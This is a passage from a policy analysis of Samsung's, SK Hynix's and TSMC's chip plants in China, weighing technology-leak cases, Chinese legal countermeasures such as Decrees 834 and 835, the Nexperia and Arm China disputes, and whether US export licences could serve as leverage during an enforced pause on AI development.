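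South Korean courts have heard a series of cases in which chip technology went to China. These cases support the leak view only if the technology left through one of the plants there, though they are often taken as evidence against the plants. If an engineer copied it in Korea, closing Xi'an or Wuxi would have made no difference.

The alleged plan to copy a Samsung chip factory seems to fit this view best. In June 2023 prosecutors in Suwon indicted a 65-year-old former Samsung executive, who was later a vice president of SK Hynix, and six other people. They accused him of trying to build the replica 1.5 km from Samsung's plant in Xi'an. The Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Executive for Replicating Samsung Electronics' Semiconductor Factory in China* lists the material he allegedly used: blueprints, the layout of the production process, and "basic engineering data", the specifications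 for keeping a cleanroom pure enough for chipmaking. South Korea classes such data as national core technology. Prosecutors valued the material at between 300 billion won (about US$236 million) and several trillion won.

The prosecutors say he had about 460 billion won from the Chinese city of Chengdu and an agreement with Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles Apple's phones, for about 8 trillion won more. He hired more than 200 specialists from Samsung and SK Hynix at high salaries. Foxconn stopped paying after 2019, and the replica was never finished. He denied the allegations, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*, and the case was still before the Suwon court in September 2025.

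The address near Xi'an does not show that the plant leaked. Prosecutors alleged that the accused obtained Samsung's designs through one of its subcontractors (Kim (2023), *Enemies at the door*). They also charged an employee of an inspection company with leaking the factory's plans (South China Morning Post (2023)), and they described the 200 recruits as key personnel in the Korean industry. If so, the secrets came from a contractor and from the Korean workforce. However, an inspection company could have obtained its drawings while working on the Xi'an buildings. The plant may also have made the location attractive for lawful reasons, since suppliers and experienced workers were already nearby.

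In the most damaging leak on record, details of Samsung's 18 nm DRAM process went to CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker. Samsung makes only NAND at its Xi'an plant, not DRAM. According to investigators, a Samsung process engineer surnamed Park copied the specifications by hand onto 12 pages of notes in September 2016 and smuggled them out of the company. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal* reports that he is now the subject of an Interpol notice.

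Another former Samsung employee, surnamed Jeon, managed equipment investment at CXMT. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung manager's apology for leaking tech to CXMT highlights tragedy* reports his court testimony on the effect of the notes. He said CXMT's first process plan was far from complete, but after Park arrived, a 615-step plan came together quickly and its order hardly changed afterwards. In 2018 CXMT committed 1.5 trillion won to buy all the equipment for its target capacity at once. Jeon testified that no company would do that unless it was certain the plan would work.

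A Seoul court sentenced Jeon to seven years in prison in April 2026, and an appeal court reduced this to five on 22 October. The former head of CXMT's first development team received six years and four months. Prosecutors had indicted ten people, including Jeon, over the leak, which the authorities say helped China towards making high-bandwidth memory (Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026)). Most of the other defendants say they did not know the plan was brought in illegally, and argue that the former Samsung engineers rebuilt the process from experience and memory.

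Other cases also point to Korea as the source of leaks. The defendant in the replica case is on trial separately in Seoul over Chengdu Gaozhen, a chipmaker he founded in 2020 with money from a Chinese local government. Prosecutors say Samsung technology let the company cut development from four or five years to eighteen months (The Asia Business Daily's *Trial of Former Samsung Executive Accused of Leaking Trade Secrets to China*). In September 2023 a Seoul court convicted executives and staff of a Korean equipment supplier of passing Samsung and SK Hynix technology to China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix Semiconductor Technology Leak to China*.

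Only one of these cases clearly involves an operation in China. In 2022, an employee of SK Hynix's Chinese subsidiary opened the company's internal document system and printed or photographed secrets about image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in cameras. He had received job offers from companies including HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm, and he used some of the material in his résumé. In August 2026, an appeal court upheld his eighteen-month sentence (The Asia Business Daily's *Former SK hynix Employee Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months*). Evertiq's *Former SK hynix employee jailed for leaking information to Chinese firm* (2026) places him at the company's "office in China" and reports that SK Hynix recovered most of what he took.

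This case supports the leak view less than it might. The secrets were not about the DRAM made in Wuxi or the NAND made in Dalian, and he took them from a company server he could reach from China. A sales office with the same access would have carried the same risk. But prosecutors also charged him over papers on hybrid bonding, a way of joining stacked chips that matters for future high-bandwidth memory. The court acquitted him on that charge because the technology did not fully meet the ministry's definition of "advanced technology". So an employee in China could apparently reach material well beyond what the plants there make.

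A Chinese former employee of SK Hynix received five years in prison in May 2025 for printing about 4,000 pages on solutions to manufacturing problems shortly before joining Huawei in 2022 (IANS's *Chinese ex-SK hynix worker sentenced to 5 years in prison*). The case supports neither side unless we know whether the employee printed the pages at a plant in China or elsewhere.

The court record probably understates how much know-how leaks through the plants. South Korean prosecutors mostly catch people who took documents and are within reach of South Korean law. A Chinese engineer who leaves Wuxi for a local rival with nothing but experience may break no law and would not appear in the record. If the CXMT defendants are right that a group of engineers can rebuild a process from memory, that kind of loss could be serious.

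CXMT's behaviour suggests that this leak has limits, though. SK Hynix had been making DRAM in Wuxi for ten years when CXMT went looking for a process in 2016, yet CXMT offered Samsung engineers at least twice their after-tax pay and hired some of them under the name of a fertiliser company. Staff who ran a process evidently did not know enough, or did not know the right things, to replace the people who had designed it. That protection would weaken if development work also moved to China, which would happen if SK Hynix won permission for 300-layer research in Dalian. A leak from such a project would be worth much more than one from a production line.

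### Orders that train Chinese toolmakers

A new chipmaking machine has to pass qualification before a fab will rely on it. The chipmaker runs test wafers through it for months and compares the results with those from its existing machines, and the toolmaker corrects the faults. A demanding customer therefore helps the toolmaker improve its machines, and that customer's approval helps the toolmaker sell them to others.

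In August 2026, three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Samsung and SK Hynix were evaluating etching tools from Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), a Shanghai company, for possible use in their Chinese fabs (Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026)). Two of them said the tests had begun about two years earlier, when the companies feared losing access to American machines. The companies also worried that Washington might restrict the repair and servicing of Western machines already installed. The sources described the Chinese tools as a reserve for maintaining and upgrading existing lines, not for expanding them.

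Samsung told Reuters that it had neither tested AMEC's machines for Xi'an nor considered doing so. SK Hynix at first declined to comment, according to TrendForce (2026), but also denied testing them for its Chinese plants. Korea JoongAng Daily reported a narrower denial, that neither company had done any testing that violates US regulations. That denial could be true even if the tests happened, because the House committee's proposal to forbid fabs that use allied equipment from also using Chinese equipment implies that no such general ban exists now.

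The companies have good reason to deny the tests, since they need Washington to renew their licences every year. Reuters' sources were specific about the supplier, the type of tool, the starting date and the motive, but all were anonymous. Some kind of evaluation probably took place. But TechNode points out that neither company has a confirmed order and that the evaluations do not show that AMEC's tools passed production qualification.

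Even if the tests happened, AMEC does not depend on them for practice. YMTC, which makes the same kind of chip as the Xi'an plant, already uses AMEC's tools, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, has bought at least 800 of them, according to a Taiwanese report that TrendForce cites. Chinese toolmakers held 14% of their home market in 2023, up from 6% in 2020, by the committee's figures. Deutsche Bank expects four leading Chinese toolmakers to take 25% to 30% of China's spending on wafer-fabrication equipment in 2026. The two estimates may not count the same things, but growth of that size can hardly have come from trials at two or three foreign-owned plants. The Korean firms could mainly give AMEC credibility, which would help it sell outside China.

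A foreign chipmaker can give that help without a fab in China. In December 2025 Republican lawmakers criticized Intel for evaluating tools from ACM Research, a Californian company with deep ties to China, for its most advanced process (Alper (2025), in *Republican lawmakers decry Intel's testing of Chinese-linked tools after Reuters report*). The US government had already sanctioned two of ACM's units.

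The reported tests are also a problem for anyone who wants to close the leak by tightening the licences. If Reuters' sources are right, the Korean companies turned to AMEC because they doubted that American supplies would last, so each new restriction gives them another reason to use Chinese tools. The committee's ban on mixing allied and Chinese tools would remove that option. If the US also refused to license American equipment, the plants would have no obvious source of new etching machines, and their owners would have to run the plants down.

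### Chips sold to Chinese buyers

The United States has no general ban on sales of ordinary NAND and DRAM, so Samsung currently breaks no rule by selling storage chips to a Chinese data centre. Under an enforced pause, the same sale could become a leak, depending on how much those chips contribute to AI training.

Samsung supplied 33.5% of China's NAND market in the second quarter of 2026 and SK Hynix supplied 17%, which together is slightly more than half. The figures come from the research firm Omdia, in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Some of those chips come from Korea, however, and the Chinese plants also export. Samsung says the Xi'an upgrade will serve customers around the world, including in the United States.

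Closing the plants would therefore not end the sales, and keeping them open would not require the sales to continue. To end the sales, a coalition would have to order Samsung and SK Hynix to stop selling to Chinese buyers from any factory. The plants' location makes such an order harder to enforce, because customs can check chips shipped from Korea to China but not chips made in Xi'an for a customer there.

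TSMC's reported halt to Chinese orders under the US rule of November 2026 is the first test of such a rule. The company apparently obeyed because it depends on American equipment everywhere it operates. Samsung and SK Hynix depend on that equipment too, but they would give up much more by obeying, and a Chinese customer that lost Samsung's storage chips could buy from YMTC instead.

### Whether pressure on the plants helps YMTC

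The companies' defenders argue that weakening the plants causes a bigger loss than any leak, because the plants hold market share that would otherwise strengthen a Chinese rival. Chinese phone makers and data centres will buy memory regardless, so if US rules keep the Korean-owned plants on older processes, buyers will move to YMTC. YMTC will then earn the revenue, fill its factories and improve faster.

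Executives of both companies have warned publicly that geopolitical tensions are undermining their operations in China, and Reuters concluded that the regulatory difficulties had "contributed to" their loss of market share to YMTC. Seoul has also treated the plants' supply of machines as a national concern. In October 2023 the presidential office announced that Washington would let the plants receive machines without individual approvals (Huang and Lu, in *Easing US export controls won't reverse dwindling foreign capital*).

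The main evidence is Omdia's estimate of who supplies China's NAND market. The last row of the table is the remainder.

| Supplier | Share in 2025 | Share in second quarter of 2026 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC | 28% | 38.5% | +10.5 |
| Samsung | 36% | 33.5% | −2.5 |
| SK Hynix | 20% | 17% | −3 |
| All others | 16% | 11% | −5 |

YMTC overtook Samsung, which fits the argument that pressure on the plants helps the Chinese rival. But the two Korean companies lost only 5.5 of the 10.5 points that YMTC gained. Nearly half of the gain came from suppliers with no NAND fab in China, and American licensing of the Korean-owned plants cannot explain their losses.

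The timing is also a problem. The annual licences began only in January 2026, and process conversions are slow, so the stricter regime can hardly have reduced sales by that spring. If US policy hurt sales, it did so earlier, through the uncertainty that began in October 2022. Even then, it was not the only cause, because Samsung had stopped putting new equity into Xi'an in 2020, two years before the controls.

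Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Samsung and SK Hynix have expanded NAND production in China since 2025, and a senior SK Hynix executive told the paper that China's share of the company's output had stayed largely unchanged. Both firms are raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*. They lost market share in China while making more chips there, so part of the explanation must be who was buying and where the chips went.

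Chinese policy is one likely cause. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip companies, complained to the US trade representative that Beijing heavily subsidises domestic firms and steers demand towards them. The Congressional Research Service observes that China restricts foreign firms' access to its market as its own firms become more capable. If so, Samsung and SK Hynix hold their share only as long as Beijing finds their chips useful, and looser American rules would delay the loss without preventing it. Huang and Lu argued in autumn 2023, when Washington was giving the Korean plants their most generous terms, that Chinese investment would drive the growth of chipmaking capacity in China.

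The AI boom may also have raised YMTC's share of the Chinese market. Memory is scarce worldwide, and Samsung and SK Hynix can sell to data centres almost anywhere, while political resistance limits YMTC's sales abroad. In July 2026 the committee's chairman and a Democratic colleague urged the commerce secretary not to let American companies buy memory from Chinese firms, even during the shortage (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026)). If the Korean companies sent more of their output elsewhere while YMTC sold mainly at home, YMTC's share in China would rise without any failure in Xi'an.

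YMTC has also become a better competitor. Most of its chips have 160 or 232 layers, and it makes a small number with 294, according to Reuters' sources. Samsung's Xi'an plant and SK Hynix's Dalian plant were making chips with about 200 and 192 layers, respectively. Samsung already sells 286-layer chips and SK Hynix 321-layer ones outside China, so their Chinese plants are behind their best products. American restrictions probably account for some of that gap, and this is the most convincing part of the companies' case.

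Omdia's figures cannot show how large that part is. They compare one quarter with a whole year, and Reuters does not say whether the shares are of revenue or of bits of storage, which matters when prices are rising steeply. Even with a smaller share, Samsung sold more in China than before if the NAND market there grew by more than about 7.5% between the two periods. The figures cover only NAND, so they do not apply to Wuxi. Above all, they cannot show how YMTC would have done if the Korean-owned plants had been free to upgrade.

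Supporters of tighter controls dispute the general claim that restrictions help Chinese rivals. The House committee argues, about toolmakers, that China already prioritises its domestic industry so highly that cutting foreign sales would not change its goals, and that Chinese firms may be unable to absorb more money. The state's main chip investment fund has raised about US$100 billion over three rounds. The argument is reasonable for subsidies but weaker for customers, because YMTC can receive all the state money it can use and still benefit when a phone maker switches from Samsung.

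The companies' argument is much stronger for the years before an enforced pause than for the pause itself. YMTC can take over Samsung's customers today because it can still add capacity. Deutsche Bank estimates that the four leading Chinese toolmakers will supply at most 30% of China's wafer-fabrication equipment in 2026, and most of the rest comes from companies in coalition countries. If the coalition stopped selling equipment to all of China, YMTC would struggle to build new lines, however many customers the Korean-owned plants left behind. Before a pause, any market share YMTC gained would help pay for machines that it would still have after those sales stopped.

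## The view that the plants are a hostage

The hostage view concerns what the coalition's own members might lose through the four plants, whereas the leak view concerns what China might gain from them. In the strategic sense, a hostage is something that one side values and the other can harm, which makes the first side hold back from things it would otherwise do. The holder need not want the thing itself, and may not even have to make a threat. If South Korea stayed out of an enforced pause because it feared for the plants in Xi'an and Wuxi, they would have worked as hostages before Beijing did anything.

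### Hostages, promises and sunk capital

Much of the logic behind this view comes from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) by Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied threats and bargaining. Rulers once exchanged hostages by agreement. A king whose son lived at a rival's court had a strong reason to keep the peace, so the rival could believe the king's promises. Schelling described the nuclear "balance of terror" as a modern version of this practice, with whole populations as the hostages.

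For the threat to work, Beijing would have to convince Seoul that it would harm the plants if South Korea joined the pause and leave them alone if South Korea stayed out. If Seoul expected Beijing to harm the plants either way, the threat would give it no reason to stay out.

Oliver Williamson, another American economist, applied the idea to business in "Credible Commitments: Using Hostages to Support Exchange" (1983). A supplier may hesitate to build a special factory for one customer, who could later walk away. The customer can reassure the supplier by putting up something it would lose by leaving. Williamson warned that a holder who wants the hostage for itself may invent a breach of contract to keep it, so the best hostage is precious to its owner and of little use to the holder. He gave the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and would do better to send the plainer one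 as a hostage.

Samsung and SK Hynix did not build their Chinese plants to reassure anyone, but a company can give a hostage by accident. Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) explains how, through what it calls the "obsolescing bargain". Before a foreign company invests, it has more bargaining power, because the host government wants its money and skills and offers good terms. Once the company has sunk its capital into a mine or an oil field, it cannot take the investment away. Local people learn to run the site, and the government can demand higher taxes or a share of the ownership.

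This story fits chip plants only in part. Samsung cannot move its Xi'an fabs out of China. But a mine keeps most of its value if its foreign owner leaves, while a fab needs a steady supply of parts, service visits and new recipes, as well as new machines every few years to stay competitive. The owner has to invest again each time, so the host has to keep it willing to do so.

American policy weakens this protection, because Samsung can offer Beijing newer technology only as far as Washington allows. If BIS strictly enforced its policy against upgrades, a plant would become more like Vernon's mine, with a fixed stock of ageing equipment and an owner who has little more to offer. YMTC's growth also gives Beijing less reason to protect the Korean plants.

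### What Beijing could do to a plant

The Chinese government has been adding legal powers for such disputes since 2020, when the Commerce Ministry created an "unreliable entity list" for foreign companies. In 2021 it added the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and rules against complying with foreign sanctions. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, went further with Decree 834, on the security of industrial and supply chains, and Decree 835, on foreign laws that reach into China, as American export controls do.

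An enforced pause would give Beijing grounds to use both. Article 15 of Decree 834 lets the government punish foreign companies that break off normal dealings with Chinese customers and harm China's supply chains. The law firm Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) concludes that this could cover a company that refuses to sell to Chinese buyers because of foreign export controls. A coalition would be asking Samsung and SK Hynix to refuse such sales.

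Under Decree 835, once the Ministry of Justice identifies a foreign measure as unlawful, nobody in China may help carry it out. The ban would apply to the plants, which belong to subsidiaries registered in China. Debevoise interprets the decree as allowing these subsidiaries to apply for a waiver. A plant might then need a licence from Washington to receive spare parts and a waiver from Beijing to obey the licence's conditions.

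Inspections would be the mildest step. Decree 835 lets the Ministry of Justice inspect sites and collect documents. According to Mondaq's *China's Mechanism For Industrial And Supply Chain Resilience And Security*, the Commerce Ministry issued rules in June 2026 for supply-chain investigations, which it can open on its own initiative or after a complaint. An inspection could still do lasting damage if officials copied documents containing a chipmaker's manufacturing recipes.

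Beijing can also use ordinary safety rules against the plants. In 2017, after the Korean conglomerate Lotte gave up land for an American missile-defence battery in South Korea, Chinese authorities closed dozens of its supermarkets, citing fire-safety faults. If SK Hynix did promise to keep its prices low in China, the competition authorities also have grounds to act against it at Dalian, since memory prices have risen steeply.

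**Blocking exports of finished chips** would cost the owners more. China's Export Control Law of 2020 lets the government stop goods from leaving on national security grounds. Decree 834 also lets it restrict the trade of a particular foreign company and any firm that company effectively controls. A block at Xi'an would cut off Samsung's customers abroad. If the Wuxi plant sends its wafers to Korea for EUV steps, a ban that also covered unfinished wafers would stop most of its production.

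The Chinese government could also use Decree 834 to force a plant to keep producing. When a threat to a "critical" sector endangers national security, Article 11 allows the government to order emergency production and supply. It has yet to clarify which sectors are on the list, according to *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, a commentary by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that includes a translation of the decree. If memory chips are on the list, officials could order Samsung to keep its Xi'an plant running and tell it whom to supply.

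**Preventing staff from leaving** would put people at risk as well as property. Article 16 of Decree 834 requires everyone in China to carry out the government's countermeasures and allows the government to restrict the travel of those who do not. Debevoise warns that foreign nationals working in China could be unable to leave. An older law on entry and exit lets Chinese courts stop foreigners from leaving while a civil case against them is open. A Korean manager who shut down a line on orders from Seoul might fall under either law. The Korean engineers helping with the Xi'an upgrade are also exposed.

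Legal grounds for a forced sale are harder to find. China's rules on security reviews of foreign investment, in force since 2021, let officials order an investor to sell shares or assets if it skipped a required review or defied the result. The rules might cover new investment in a plant, but probably not a fab that opened in 2006 or 2014.

A lawsuit is a more likely route. Decree 835 allows any Chinese company harmed by someone's compliance with an unlawful foreign measure to sue for damages. A Chinese phone maker whose memory supply was cut off could sue Samsung, ask the court to freeze Samsung's shares in the Xi'an company, and have them sold if Samsung lost the case and did not pay. Zhong Lun cites a Nanjing case in which a Chinese company recovered more than 80 million yuan from a foreign business partner that had stopped payments because of another country's sanctions.

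Article 20 of the Foreign Investment Law generally protects foreign investments from expropriation, according to NPC Observer's *Summary of China's New Foreign Investment Law* (2019). The state may take them only in "special circumstances" and for the public interest, and it must promptly pay fair compensation. Freezing a plant's assets would be cheaper because it requires no compensation, and the owner would keep title. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law allows such freezes, as does Decree 835 for companies on a new "Malicious Entity List".

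The owners could not easily move their equipment out of Beijing's reach beforehand. Zhong Lun warns that Beijing might treat even moving a production line from China to South-East Asia as interrupting normal transactions.

Beijing has begun to use these powers more often. It added 67 companies to its unreliable entity list in 2025, up from three in 2024, according to *Caught In The Crossfire*, a review by the law firm Jones Day. In May 2026 the Commerce Ministry issued its first order forbidding compliance with foreign sanctions, which covered American sanctions on five Chinese companies. In August the Ministry of Justice used Decree 835 against European Union investigations into foreign subsidies, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*. All of these actions were listings or orders not to comply, and none took a foreign company's factory. The best evidence of a chip company losing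 its Chinese plants comes from the Netherlands.

### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers buy in very large numbers. It is based in Nijmegen and was once part of the Dutch electronics company Philips. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia makes wafers in Germany and England and has long sent many of them to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which cuts them into chips, then packages and tests the chips.

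In late September 2025 the Dutch government took effective control of Nexperia's decisions under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law. It cited poor governance and a risk to Europe's chip supply, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs in Nexperia* (2026). Wingtech remained the owner. In October the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights in Nexperia under independent administration.

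China responded the same month by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips from its Chinese plant. Honda had to stop making some cars, and Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Beijing lifted the block after President Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of October. In November the Dutch government suspended its order, calling this a "show of goodwill".

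The export block clearly put pressure on the Dutch government, since the shortage of a cheap part stopped car factories on several continents within weeks. It is less clear whether the block forced the Dutch to retreat. China lifted it after talks with the United States, before the Dutch government gave up its powers. The Dutch court's suspension of Zhang stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control of the company.

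Nexperia, the Dutch parent, did not get its Chinese business back either. It had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, which accused it of disrupting production. Nexperia answered that the Chinese unit was ignoring its instructions. By the end of 2025 Nexperia had lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and removed them from its accounts, effective 1 October. It booked one-off losses of US$1.18 billion for the year, nearly three times its operating income before such items, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

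The plant in China kept operating without its owner's wafers. Its top executive said in August 2026 that it had begun mass production on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after the cut-off (China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026)). China Daily is a state newspaper, and the claim came from a product launch. But reporting from Taiwan also describes a Chinese business separating from the European one (Li (2026), in *One Nexperia, two supply chains?*).

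The Dutch parent has been replacing the lost capacity with production in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue rose 9.3% to US$389 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). That is about three-quarters of its average quarterly revenue in 2025, when its accounts included the Chinese units for nine months.

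The dispute has since moved into the courts of both countries:

- In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (US$1.2 billion) and the return of its control. In August that court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's shares in the five Chinese subsidiaries.
- Nexperia is suing Wingtech and others in the Netherlands for about US$2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). On 2 November a court in The Hague barred the Chinese unit from using a Chinese judgment within the EU to limit Nexperia's patent rights.
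- On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Fines for disobedience can reach €300 million.

Wingtech says it will appeal and that the Dutch ruling has no legal effect in China. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech also says the officials appointed by the Dutch court to oversee Nexperia proposed splitting the company, with Wingtech keeping the Chinese part and outside investors controlling the rest. The officials deny trying to divide Nexperia, but say the Chinese subsidiaries have in effect already separated.

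Wingtech lost 623 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, after a profit of 1.5 billion yuan a year earlier. Yicai Global attributes the loss to the dispute.

The Nexperia affair is an imperfect guide to the four plants. Nexperia had a Chinese parent with reason to fight for it, whereas the Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants have no Chinese majority shareholder. A packaging plant for simple chips can also switch to wafers from Chinese fabs far more easily than a memory fab can replace its etching machines.

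Two features carry over better. Beijing was willing to stop exports from a plant on its own soil during a dispute with a coalition government, and things did not return to how they had been after it lifted the block. A government deciding whether to give in to a threat against Xi'an would have to consider that the plant might not come back under its owner's control even if the government gave in.

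### Arm China

An earlier case shows how a foreign company can lose control of its Chinese business without any government order. Arm, a British company, licenses the processor designs used in most mobile phones. In 2018 it sold 51% of its Chinese business, Arm China, to a group of Chinese investors. In June 2020 Arm China's board voted to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest, but he refused to leave.

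Allen Wu was Arm China's registered legal representative and held its official seal, the stamp that makes documents binding in China. For almost two years he ran the company against the wishes of Arm and the board. He lost his position in April 2022, when the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative. Arm's prospectus for its 2023 share sale still warned investors that neither Arm nor SoftBank, its Japanese parent, controlled Arm China, which accounted for about 24% of Arm's revenue in the year to March 2023.

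No evidence shows that Beijing told Wu to stay. But the outcome depended on a local register kept by Chinese officials, who could delay or speed up a change of manager at a Korean-owned subsidiary in the same way. Samsung and SK Hynix appoint the managers of their Chinese companies themselves, so a repeat is less likely as long as those managers remain loyal.

### How the threat could divide the coalition

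Of the coalition's five members, South Korea has by far the most to lose from action against these plants. The AI boom has increased its exposure because the Korean companies cannot easily replace the output. Samsung does not expect a meaningful increase in its wafer capacity before 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, and prices for ordinary memory have risen even faster than those for HBM. SK Hynix also raised the value of what Beijing could threaten by investing more than 1 trillion won in Wuxi and Dalian in 2025, including 440.6 billion at Dalian, 52% more than in 2024.

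Taiwan's stake in Nanjing is small by comparison, and Taipei has much more to fear from Chinese military and trade pressure, which Beijing could apply without the plant. The Netherlands and Japan own none of the four plants. The United States has an indirect interest in Dalian through Solidigm.

The coalition would need South Korea more than most of its members, because an enforced pause would fail if the country that leads in HBM kept selling it to China. Beijing could therefore put pressure on Seoul, which has the most at stake, and seriously damage the whole coalition if Seoul gave way. It could also make an offer to Seoul alone. For example, it could grant waivers under Decree 835 to Korean companies that kept supplying Chinese customers, while putting American companies on its lists.

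The Nexperia affair gives Seoul another reason to worry. The export block hurt carmakers in several countries, and it ended after Xi met Trump, not the Dutch prime minister. Washington would probably lead the coalition in an enforced pause, but the largest plants at risk would be Korean. Because Washington would bear little of the loss, it may be too willing to run the risk. Seoul knows this and might ask for compensation or an exemption for its plants before agreeing to anything.

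South Korea has given some ground under Chinese pressure before. In October 2017, after months of boycotts and the closure of Lotte's shops, it told Beijing that it was not considering further American missile-defence batteries and would not join a regional missile shield, but it kept the battery already there. This is only one case, but South Korea could plausibly respond in a similar way during a pause. It depends on American chip tools and on the American army, so it would probably not leave the coalition. It would be more likely to join late or enforce the rules loosely.

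### How strong a hostage the plants would be

A plant's dependence on its owner's supplies is a good reason to doubt that Beijing would seize it in order to keep it. If Beijing seized Samsung's Xi'an plant, it would get machines that need foreign parts and engineers, and Samsung's designers would still be in Korea. That dependence is a weaker reason to doubt that Beijing would threaten a plant, because a threat depends on what the owner would lose. By Williamson's test, a fab that China cannot run is a better hostage than one it can, since Beijing would lose less by shutting it down.

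The plants' dependence on foreign supplies also weakens the threat. If the coalition cut off equipment and parts to every fab in China, it would ruin the four plants itself. Beijing could still stop the last chips from leaving, hold staff or copy documents, but most of the harm would already be done. Its threat to the plants would therefore be strongest before the coalition acted, or under a pause that kept the plants supplied. South Korea would consider the loss of Xi'an and Wuxi when deciding whether to join, no matter which side closed them.

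Seizing a plant would also frighten other foreign investors, whom Beijing still wants. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry said it had used its unreliable entity list against only a very small number of foreign companies and welcomed businesses from all countries (quoted by Debevoise). In August 2026 China answered new American restrictions by punishing six US organisations and tightening controls on drone exports, and the ministry called this response "overall restrained" (China Daily, *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs*, 2026).

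Beijing can also apply pressure without touching a foreign factory. In November 2025 it suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons, to the United States. The suspension was due to expire on 27 November 2026, so Beijing could restore the ban by letting the suspension lapse, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). A threat to metal supplies would affect American buyers directly, whereas a threat to the plants would put pressure on Washington mainly through Seoul.

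These reasons for restraint might not hold in an enforced pause. Beijing would see an attempt to halt its AI development as far more hostile than any chip rule so far, and it would have less to lose once a coalition had stopped selling equipment to China. The risk of scaring investors also deters open expropriation much more than it deters inspections, export blocks and court orders, which have a legal form and can be reversed. Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries were not expropriated, and the Dutch parent still claims them as its own, but its requests for their financial data have had no substantive reply, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

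## The view that the plants are a bargaining chip

Beijing would have power over the plants because they are in China, and the coalition would too, because the plants need its machines, parts and engineers. On the bargaining-chip view, the coalition could offer to keep supplying the plants if China stopped training frontier AI models, and threaten to cut them off if it refused. No government has proposed such a trade, but since January 2026 Washington has had a suitable tool in the annual licence, and SK Hynix has already tried to bargain with American officials over one.

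### What a licence can do that a ban cannot

A permanent ban leaves a government little to bargain with, because the other side has already suffered the loss and has no reason to change its behaviour unless it believes the ban might end. Standing permission, such as the VEU status the Korean plants had until the end of 2025, also gives a government little leverage, because the plants kept the benefit without anyone having to do anything for it.

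Each December, BIS can renew the yearly licence unchanged, raise the quantities, add a type of machine, cut the quantities or let the permission run out. It can widen the licence as a reward or narrow it as a penalty, and undo either change a year later. Because the amounts are secret, it can also make small changes without either side having to admit a concession.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished between deterrence, which uses threats to keep an opponent from acting, and "compellence", which uses threats to make an opponent act. An enforced pause would need compellence, since China would have to stop something it is already doing. Schelling argued that such a threat needs a deadline, because otherwise the opponent can keep putting off compliance. It also needs a believable assurance that the pressure will end once the opponent complies. A licence that expires every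 December provides a deadline. The 2026 expiry falls ten days before the US-China trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. Nothing shows that either government has linked the two dates, but a negotiator easily could.

SK Hynix was negotiating two licences for its Dalian plant in the autumn of 2026, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026), a Reuters report. One would cover equipment to keep the plant running in 2027, and the other would cover new machines for a largely empty building. The first works mainly as a threat, because refusing it would damage a working plant, and the second works mainly as a reward, because it would let the company expand.

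The coalition could use either licence as leverage over China only if Beijing wanted the plants supplied, the coalition could stop supplying them and bear the consequences, and it would resume supplies if Beijing complied.

### Who wants the licences most

Beijing has good reasons to want the plants supplied. Samsung and SK Hynix sell about half the NAND that Chinese customers buy, and their factories employ thousands of people and bring in new investment. But a refusal to supply the plants would also help Beijing in some ways, since it would push the Korean companies towards Chinese toolmakers and some of their customers towards YMTC.

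China's public complaints are mostly about other controls. In a Bloomberg article carried by The Business Times, Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except Taiwan. He was talking about limits on AI chips.

When Beijing's newspapers do discuss the plants, they present them as a Korean interest. In November 2026, after the Dalian dispute became public, *Why resisting US pressure matters for South Korean chipmakers*, in the state-run Global Times, called Chinese production capacity "a valuable asset for South Korean chipmakers" and urged the companies not to give in to Washington. The commentary is plainly meant to divide Seoul from Washington. It does not prove that Beijing is indifferent, because a government that badly wanted the licences would have reason to hide that.

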